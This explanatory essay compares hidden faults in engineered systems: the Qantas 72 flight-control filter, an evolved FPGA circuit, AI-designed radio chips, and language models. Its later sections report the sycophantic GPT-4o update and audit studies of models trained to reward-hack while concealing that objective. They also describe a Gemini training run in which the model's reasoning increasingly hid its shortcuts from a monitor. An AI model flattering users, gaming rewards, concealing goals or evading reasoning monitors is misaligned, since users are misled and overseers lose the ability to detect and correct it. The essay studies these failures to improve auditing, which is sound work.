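This is exactly the value on the flight recorder. The evidence was stronger for Mach number, where 88% of the false values matched the altitude at the time. Some later angle-of-attack spikes did not match the altitude, so the ATSB called the link only possible for angle of attack.

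Northrop Grumman had estimated that the unit's self-tests would detect 93.5% of its failures. On flight 72 the unit correctly marked almost all its inertial data as invalid, but it sent the false angles of attack as valid. Its range check took place before the mix-up occurred, and 50.6 degrees would have passed anyway, because the permitted range was −40 to +90.

The pilots saw a message about the inertial part of unit 1, along with a stream of other cautions and brief, false stall and overspeed warnings. They could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the unit's air data, but none of the messages or procedures indicated that they should.

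### What caused the unit to fail

The ATSB knew of three such failures in 128 million hours of operation. The unit from flight 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, and a unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008. Northrop Grumman had made more than 8,000 of these units. If all had been equally likely to fail, the chance of two of the three failures occurring on the same unit would have been about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB reasonably concluded that the affected units probably had a slight hardware weakness, which mattered only when some rare event triggered it.

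Investigators never identified that event. All three failures had happened off Western Australia, and the public suspected a naval radio station near Learmonth. According to the ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), investigators flew the same aircraft near the station for about two hours and measured nothing abnormal. Tests of the unit under vibration and rapid temperature changes found no relevant fault, and neither did interference tests on another unit of the same model.

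In its final report, the ATSB judged a software error, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference all unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have disturbed one of the unit's chips, but the ATSB had too little evidence to decide whether this had happened, and testing the affected units at a suitable facility was not practical. The unit had worked normally after being switched off and on again, and its memory contained no record of the fault.

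### A repair that introduced the flaw

Airbus originally planned to use the filter from its smaller A320, which had no 1.2-second hold. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, which shared the A330's flight control design, sensors 2 and 3 temporarily gave wrong readings and the computers rejected the correct reading from sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the filter in response and added the hold. It chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value. For the same reason, the computers had to accept a fresh value before they could start another hold.

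The redesigned filter went through further safety assessment, simulation and testing. Airbus's process for the whole flight control system included peer reviews and a formal specification language that reduced coding errors. Engineers simulated the complete system before building it, then tested the real equipment on benches, on a ground rig and in flight. The final safety assessment was more than 2,000 pages long.

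That assessment listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classed it as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. Airbus set a target of less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours, which was stricter than the rules required. But the analysts found only one way it could happen, two units sending wrong data at the same time, and they calculated that this was rare enough. They also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

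Airbus gave the ATSB two reasons for missing the pattern. First, Northrop Grumman's analysis of how the unit could fail did not suggest that it might send dozens of brief false values, or spikes, in one flight, although the analysis had an "indeterminate output" category broad enough to include them. Second, Airbus had seen spikes on many flights, but very few on any one flight.

The tests had the same gap. They covered the situation that had led to the redesign and included reruns of older tests to check that nothing else had broken. The certifier was unlikely to notice the problem either. EASA, which later took over certification in Europe, said that an authority would not normally look closely at a change of this kind and that Airbus probably never discussed it with the certifier at the time.

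### What Airbus changed

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews that if the inertial fault message appeared, they should switch off the unit's air data part as well as its inertial part. When the failure occurred again in December 2008, the pilots switched off the air data part after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. The procedure worked even though nobody knew why the unit had failed.

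Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping. Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and found other weaknesses, all minor, that mattered only if another unit was already not working. Airbus told the ATSB (2011) that it had also reviewed the A320 and A380 and had changed its guidance for system designers to cover such patterns of wrong data.

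Northrop Grumman could not repair the fault because it did not know the cause. It tried adding checks on the labels and values, but these slowed the unit's most time-critical tasks, so it made an existing self-test more sensitive instead.

### Would more care have found it?

By 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and flight 72 was the only known case in which false data from one unit had made the aircraft pitch down. At that rate, 10,000 hours of test flying would have had only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of revealing the flaw, so more ordinary flying was not a realistic way to find it.

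The ATSB also noted that one event in 28 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. But that rate was about 36 times Airbus's own target, and the true rate is hard to estimate from a single event. It could plausibly be anywhere from about one event in a billion hours to one in five million, and the upper end of that range exceeds the certification limit.

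The 28 million hours are even weaker evidence that the filter was sound. Only about 44% of the fleet had this model of reference unit by the end of 2008, and the units worked properly during nearly all of the flying. As far as anyone knows, this kind of failure occurred on just three flights, and on one of them the filter let false readings through. In 2006 it had handled the failure for about 30 minutes, and in December 2008 the crew intervened within half a minute. The reference units failed so rarely that the weakness in the filter stayed hidden, much as the protective circuits on the Therac-20 had hidden its software faults.

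An engineer who thought of sending two spikes could easily have found the flaw in a simulator. A 0.4-second spike is present at the end of the hold if it begins between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first one. By moving the second spike later in steps of 0.2 seconds, the engineer would have reached that window within a few runs. Airbus already had a simulator that let engineers feed in chosen values and watch the effect.

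The 2006 failure was another chance to discover the problem. The crew reported many messages, but the unit passed its tests on the ground and went back into service. The ATSB thought there were good reasons not to investigate further, because the flight controls had behaved normally and faults in a single unit were not unusual. That was fair to the maintenance staff, but a closer look might have shown Airbus that a unit could send repeated spikes.

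More reviewers working from the same list of known failures would therefore probably have missed the flaw too. But the ATSB believed that engineers could probably have found it by systematically testing every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially as it switched between them. Nearly 20 years later, the ATSB could not establish how far Airbus had done this. Flight 72 is thus a poor example for theories about unforeseeable accidents.

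Such a search would have been impractical for the whole flight control system, which has far too many possible combinations of inputs. It was much more feasible for one small filter, and Airbus had good reason to start there because it had just redesigned that filter after a problem in flight.

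## Circuits designed by automated search that their makers could not explain

The Airbus engineers who wrote the filter that failed on flight 72 could explain why each step was there, even though they had missed how two spikes could get past it. In design by search, by contrast, a program generates many candidates, scores them, keeps the best, changes those slightly and repeats. People choose the building blocks and the scoring, but nobody decides on the individual features. The finished design may therefore work without anyone knowing why, or under what conditions it will fail.

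### A circuit that told two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search of this kind to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by loading new settings into its memory. His paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the chip as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits.

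The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal took less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, so even a chain of all 100 cells would have delayed it by less than half a microsecond, while one cycle of the faster tone lasted about 100 microseconds.

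Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of settings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, fed in ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and measured the total output voltage over each burst. If A is the sum for the five 1 kHz bursts and B the sum for the five 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

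|k₁A − k₂B|

where k₁ and k₂ were nearly equal constants. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. With equal constants, small quirks of the measurement gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search could not get past them.

The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each. After 220 generations the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd, and by about 4,100 the output was clean. He stopped the search at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. There were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (about 10⁵⁴²) possible settings.

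### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then held cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each change in place if the circuit still worked as well as before. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of those had no path to the output. Holding the ones in the top-left corner constant caused stray pulses or a small delay. Doing the same to another, whose result no other cell used, badly degraded the circuit.

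Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that all of them lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and that changing the signal delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

The later tests also showed that the circuit responded to how long its input stayed high, and that it settled on the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low. But every internal signal the researchers managed to observe stayed constant while the input was high, so they could not see how the circuit measured the time. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The researchers guessed that charge was slowly building up or draining away in some part of the chip that was not meant to store it,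 but they could not be sure.

The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, one of the two tones no longer produced a steady output.

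The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when the same settings were loaded into a different part of the same chip. Its performance also dropped on another chip of the same model. The 1,800 bits recorded every setting, but nobody could have learned from them that the circuit needed a particular temperature and a particular piece of silicon.

### Why the search used what engineers ignore

A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplify a signal so strongly that it usually ends up fully on or fully off. Digital designers use only those two states, and they normally add a clock so that every gate has time to settle before the next step. As a result, small differences in temperature or between chips rarely matter. Designers also divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, because otherwise they could not calculate what the whole circuit would do.

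Thompson deliberately imposed none of these rules. The search scored each circuit only by the voltage at the output of a real chip, so it kept any physical effect that improved the score, including effects that the digital model of the chip leaves out. He regarded this as an advantage, since it let a very small circuit do the job. But the rules also protect against hidden features, because they make a circuit insensitive to most of what its designers do not know about the chip.

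A search also tests each candidate only briefly, so it could select a circuit that works for a week and then misbehaves. The researchers concluded that the tone circuit was very unlikely to drift slowly into other behaviour, because most of its logic returned to the same fixed state every time the input went high. They could establish this without knowing how the circuit measured time.

### Making evolved circuits more robust

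The search could also correct for such dependence when the circuit was moved. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance.

Thompson therefore planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on every chip and in all these conditions would score well. He called the test equipment the "Evolvatron" (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*). Later experiments evolved a tone circuit that worked over a wide range of temperatures.

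Evolving a circuit across a range of temperatures and voltages requires more chips and equipment to control their conditions, but Thompson did not expect the search to take longer, because the chips could run in parallel. He also acknowledged that no search could cover every combination of conditions. The resulting circuit may still depend on something that nobody thought to vary, such as a nearby radio transmitter.

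Another approach is to evolve a separate circuit for each part of the temperature range. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a simple logic gate evolved at 27°C whose false response grew as the temperature rose to 180°C. Researchers then evolved a new gate for 180°C. This method needs several circuits where a conventional design might need one.

Newer chips still differ enough to change how a circuit behaves. Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They also evolved an oscillator, scoring candidates on the number of pulses they produced in a second. The winning circuit's voltage stayed high but dipped at irregular intervals, and the counter registered a pulse each time the voltage recovered. The circuit met the target pulse count, but its frequency varied by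 up to 100 Hz.

Whitley and colleagues blame the decline of this research on the chipmaker Xilinx, which withdrew the model Thompson had used. Manufacturers then began encrypting the format of their chips' settings, so researchers could no longer evolve the settings directly. Others blame slow testing and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Design by search has since produced much more useful hardware. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, late 2024) presents a method from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University for designing the metal structures that carry and shape signals on a radio chip. Engineers traditionally build these from a few familiar shapes. The new method divides the area into small tiles and decides which ones to fill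 with metal. An 18-by-18 grid allows about 10⁹⁷ patterns. A neural network trained on electromagnetic simulations predicts how a pattern will behave, so the search can try many patterns without simulating each one in full.

The researchers had some of the designs manufactured, and the circuits worked. Sengupta told The Engineer, a British magazine, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

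By June 2026 the group had a model that could produce a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Sengupta's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), a summary of an article by Sengupta himself.

The Princeton search used predictions and simulations instead of finished chips, so it could not exploit the peculiarities of one piece of silicon as Thompson's had. But if the simulator overestimates how well some kind of pattern performs, the search may favour that pattern, and the manufactured chip will then perform worse than predicted. Working prototypes are good evidence that this did not happen to those designs under the conditions in which engineers measured them.

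### How engineers check a layout they cannot interpret

Engineers can simulate a finished layout and measure the manufactured chip without understanding how the circuit works. These tests show whether a design meets its specification, but not what to change if it fails. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that no established method exists for working that out.

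They tried using a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to translate each layout into an equivalent circuit of familiar components. It received the layouts as text and had no calculator or simulator. It worked out which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts, except for one isolated tile that it missed. Its numbers were less reliable, and it came within 15% of the intended frequency for only three of the eight layouts that a search had designed.

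The researchers then gave the model seven designs from earlier searches that had failed to meet their specifications. It could change at most 12 tiles in each and request five simulations. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one design, the model identified a metal plate connected only to ground and changed two tiles to connect it to the signal path instead. It predicted that this would reduce the power lost from about 17% to 9%, and the simulated result was 10%.

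An accurate prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because a wrong account of the plate would probably have led to a wrong number. But the model's predictions were too optimistic for designs at 80 GHz, and Zhou and Sengupta did not compare its repairs with random changes under the same limits. A simple search might also have fixed some of the designs.

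Zhou and Sengupta also cite measurements of a similar filter, in which the currents formed patterns resembling components that engineers already use. These structures are hard to understand, but Sengupta's earlier remark that humans cannot understand them now looks too strong, because at least some contain recognisable parts.

Engineers can also ask for a more readable design from the start. According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, the Princeton software has one mode that prioritises performance and another that stays closer to traditional layouts, which are easier to analyse and debug.

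AI can also design circuits entirely from conventional parts. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had a language-model agent use standard engineering software to design a transmitter that works at 240 to 251 GHz. The transmitter consists of an oscillator, amplifiers, a frequency doubler and an antenna, all of which a radio engineer would recognise. Whether people can follow an automated design therefore depends partly on which parts they allow it to use.

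### From prototypes to products

Companies are now applying AI to digital chips. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI, and that it was doing similar work with the chipmaker AMD. The same month a startup said that AI agents had designed a processor core more than four times as efficient as a conventional one. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 programs the core should run well, and that the agents could use ten of them to tune their designs. The other 15 could show whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar programs, but probably not how the core would behave in a rare state that none of the 25 produced.

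Digital design rules restore much of the predictability that Thompson gave up, so these processors are unlikely to depend on temperature or on a particular piece of silicon as his circuit did. They can still contain logic errors, as any processor can.

None of the circuits described here is known to have caused an accident. Thompson found the odd features of his circuit in a laboratory, and the seven faulty Princeton designs failed in simulation against a written specification, a kind of failure that ordinary tests catch. These cases do not show how often automated design hides a hazard, or whether it does so more often than human design. A closer parallel to flight 72 would be a layout that met every requirement but malfunctioned under a condition nobody had listed, and the Princeton repair experiment did not test for one.

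## Language models with behaviours their developers did not know they had trained

A language model is also the product of an automated search, but the search adjusts billions of numbers instead of the 1,800 bits in Thompson's circuit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

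Developers write the training procedure and can record the data and reward signals they used, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. Airbus's engineers could explain why their filter held a value for 1.2 seconds, but no document explains why a model flatters its users, because nobody decided that it should. A developer may publish a specification of how its models ought to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but this does not record what a trained model actually does. Researchers are still working out how training produces particular traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, a question so far debated mostly in qualitative terms.

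### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them.

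Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the masking on the Therac-20, except that AECL chose to leave some of the protective circuits out of its next machine, while OpenAI weakened its protection by adding other things, apparently without noticing.

### Why the tests looked good

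Before releasing the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI scored it on sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

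Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, so the testers and trial users had probably met it many times, but they had no measure that counted it as a fault. The A/B test was particularly unsuited to finding flattery because its results depended partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn.

Before each release, OpenAI has experienced staff talk with the new model at length, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had good scores and satisfied trial users. It released the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

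The decision is understandable, since "slightly off" gives a manager little to act on. But none of the favourable numbers measured what felt off to the testers, so they were weak evidence about it. If OpenAI had asked the testers to investigate, they would probably have identified the problem within a few days of targeted conversations.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

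OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes add an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations

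OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. The sycophancy tests guard against a fault the company now knows about. Listening to testers who sense a problem but cannot yet describe it is more likely to catch the next unknown fault, but someone must then be willing to delay a product without measurements to support the delay.

### Planting a behaviour for others to find

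Nobody can say how many hidden features testers missed in an ordinary model. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, then asking people who do not know what the behaviour is to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment in which one group gave a model a concealed objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through shortcuts instead of doing the task as intended. The group also trained the model not to disclose this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders,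 which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret, were more useful.

Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from four teams and one model, and the teams knew there was something to look for. The same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic later had them investigate the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also describes an audit of a real product, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic examined before release for sycophancy, hidden goals and similar traits.

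### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench extends this approach to 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others have a narrow trigger. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and taught it each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to disclose the behaviour, which produced four versions of each and 56 models in all.

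The tester was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
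| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplied varied openings for the model's responses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The agent had rarely found the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's staff by chatting with the model. With the helper that had the model write the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which was the trigger condition. This gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies, and a few ordinary questions were then enough to reveal the behaviour.

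Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the three helpers. They raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against disclosure. Full access to a model's internal numbers is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation of what they do, as it was with the settings of Thompson's circuit.

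The agent also failed to use evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool pointed to patterns associated with programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People at the FAA had similar trouble with MCAS, which they could have pieced together from several documents.

The agent reliably identified flattery just by chatting, which supports the view that OpenAI could have found it in the GPT-4o update by looking. The agent identified a model's deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 runs, and in 41 of 64 with Petri's longer conversations. A release test for compliments alone would therefore have missed part of the problem.

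### What knowledge of the design is worth

The way the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool the agent used. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

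The helper that had models continue plain text reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because those models had learned from similar text. Knowing how the developers trained a model helps a tester choose a suitable tool and avoid one that makes the results worse.

Tests can miss a trained behaviour when the testers do not know what to look for. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. A fixed set of tests detected nothing when the testers did not know which politician it was, even if they knew the trigger condition. Once they knew the name, the best test succeeded 17% of the time.

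None of these percentages is an estimate of how many unknown behaviours a tester would find in an ordinary model. Planting a behaviour can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. On average these models had 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Some could answer only yes or no, without explaining, which made them harder to audit. When the models were retrained, one tool for reading their internal activity improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. Wang and colleagues also trained models to make biased medical decisions, and an AI auditor's success at finding the bias again correlated with measures of this kind.

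Other features of the experiment make the task easier than testing a model before a real release. AuditBench's planted behaviours came from narrow training, which can leave clear traces inside a model, while ordinary training may spread a behaviour more widely. The agent also had ten guesses and a guarantee that there was something to find. A newer agent might do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results are more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

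### A penalty on the wrong text

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers, because they can read how a model arrived at its answer. Developers can also monitor the reasoning automatically, for example by searching it for signs of a shortcut.

In October 2026, Google described a training error that had undermined the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards both.

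Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The error happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model, so it did not affect Gemini 4 Argon.

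Suppose a monitor estimates the number of shortcuts by counting these terms. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts there really were, the same count meant about three times as many at the end as at the start:

(1 + 0.26) / (1 − 0.61) = 1.26 / 0.39 ≈ 3.2

Someone who did not know about the penalty would have seen the count fall by 61% and concluded that training was working. The monitor would have been working as its makers intended, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. That light stopped matching the valve's position because a part stuck, but in Google's run, training itself changed how the signal related to the behaviour. A check of the monitor at the start of training would therefore not have been valid at the end.

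Google also found that the model's mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from a single comparison. It does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, which might have happened anyway as the model learned which shortcuts increased its reward.

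Reading the reasoning was still useful, because even at the end it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. It had already left out about one in nine before the penalty had much effect. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule keeps the reasoning informative only if no penalty affects it in practice, so anyone who relies on the monitor needs to know how training went as well as what the policy was. Checking the solutions directly, as Google did here, gives a second measurement that does not depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

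### Harm, reversal and inspection

The harm in these cases was smaller than in the aircraft and radiotherapy accidents, or at least much harder to see. The planted behaviours stayed in laboratories, and Google's error affected an experimental run. Only the GPT-4o update reached the public. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health, make them emotionally dependent or encourage them to take risks, but gave no count of people harmed. Such harm is harder to trace than the damage from a crash, because someone who quits a job after a flattering conversation may never suspect that the software influenced them.

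OpenAI reversed its update within about five days of starting the release. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and airlines may not finish installing the LEAP-1B smoke fix until 2028. But the update had reached ChatGPT's users within two days, much faster than a new aircraft enters service, and restoring the old model could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. A developer can reverse an update this way only if the model runs on its own computers, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

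Language models are much easier to test repeatedly than the machines in the earlier cases. Fritz Hager had to practise his typing to reproduce the Therac-25 overdose, and investigators never made Qantas flight 72's faulty instrument fail again. Running 16 audits on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools produced 11,648 audits without putting a passenger or patient at risk.

Testers can also run a new test on an old model. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. A model with this ability could leave out what a monitor looks for. Nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not yet exist.

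## Whether anyone knew: the cases compared

In each case so far, one fact would probably have changed the outcome if the right person had known it in time. Picking out that fact takes some judgement, because every accident had several causes.

| Case and decisive fact | Who knew | Written record | Who lacked it | Channel that failed | Test or sentence that would have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
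| 737 MAX: one false sensor reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly | Some Boeing engineers | Boeing's internal records; fragments in certification documents | Pilots, the FAA's training officials, Boeing's chief project engineer | Safety assessment and pilots' manual | Test: feed MCAS a false high reading in a simulator |
| SAS 751: a surge could make ATR add power | Nobody, though McDonnell Douglas knew the function | Two manuals described the function but not the danger | SAS, its pilots, the FAA | The maker's analysis, then the airline's reading of the manuals | Sentence: a surge can activate ATR |
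| LEAP-1B, New Orleans: a protective device could fill the cockpit with smoke | Boeing knew of smoke in a cabin nine months earlier | Boeing's review of the Havana flight | Many pilots | Bulletins to crews | Sentence: smoke after a bird strike may come from the damaged engine |
| Chernobyl: a shutdown could first raise the power | The Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET | Letters of 1983 and 1984 | Reactor crews | Operating instructions | Sentence: with few rods in the core, the shutdown button can raise the power |
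| Three Mile Island: the pressurizer level could rise while the reactor lost water | Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox and another utility | Memos and a technical report | Plant operators | Notices from the manufacturer and regulator to utilities | Sentence: a rising level does not prove that the reactor is full |
| Air France 447: crews who lost their speed readings rarely used the procedure | Airbus, Air France and EASA knew of the icing, but apparently nobody had compared the crews' reactions | Crews' incident reports | Pilots | The path from incident reports to training | Test: freeze the probes without warning in a simulated cruise |
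| Ariane 5: BH would outgrow 16 bits | Nobody, though separate teams knew the limit and the rocket's speed | Separate documents | Testers and reviewers | The unit's specification | Test: run the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Therac-25, Tyler: a fast correction could leave the X-ray current on with no target | Nobody, as far as anyone can show | None | AECL, hospitals, regulators | None for the fault, but AECL did not pass on news of earlier overdoses | Test: correct the mode within eight seconds |
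| Qantas 72: two brief false readings could get past the filter | Nobody | None | Everyone | None | Test: send a second spike as the 1.2-second hold ends |
| GPT-4o update: the model had become much more flattering | Nobody clearly, though some testers sensed a problem | Testers' comments | The managers who approved the release | The path from testers' impressions to the release decision | Test: score ordinary conversations for flattery |

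### Four situations and their remedies

Boeing's dealings with the FAA's training officials are the clearest case of people withholding a fact they knew. Boeing admitted that two of its employees knew the officials' information was outdated, so a better process for writing manuals would not have helped. The remedy is to require disclosure, penalize silence, and give the certifier a way to hear from engineers who have no stake in the answer.

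In the SAS, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island cases, somebody had recorded at least part of the danger, but the people who needed the information had not absorbed it. Another document would have done little good. Somebody has to turn such information into an instruction, such as "leave the emergency pumps running", and then check that crews can follow it under stress.

Sometimes people know a fact and judge it irrelevant. The Ariane developers decided that BH needed no protection, Boeing's review board saw no safety concern in the smoke on the Havana flight, and the authorities thought a written procedure had dealt with frozen probes. The remedy is to record the reason for such a decision and the condition under which that reason holds, and to reconsider the decision when the condition changes. It also helps to tell someone with different experience. A pilot who heard about Havana might have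 asked where the smoke would go if a bird hit the left engine.

Nobody knew about the gap in the A330's filter, so nobody could have disclosed it. Engineers can search where a fault is most likely, such as in a filter they have just redesigned. They can also add protection that works whatever the cause, like the beam cut-off circuit that AECL eventually fitted to the Therac-25. Disclosure helps only after the feature has caused a problem, as when Airbus sent crews an instruction after the Qantas accident.

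### Cases that fit badly

In the Three Mile Island case, a manager at Babcock & Wilcox who handled the engineer's memo insisted that communication had not failed and that the matter had simply had a low priority, according to Perrow (1981) in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. If he was right, the company received the warning but judged the danger less pressing than its other work, and better communication would not have prevented the accident.

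Chernobyl also belongs in two groups. The plant's director probably received a letter without seeing the danger in it, while the designers believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The manuals at SAS described ATR, but nobody anywhere had recognised that a surge could trigger it.

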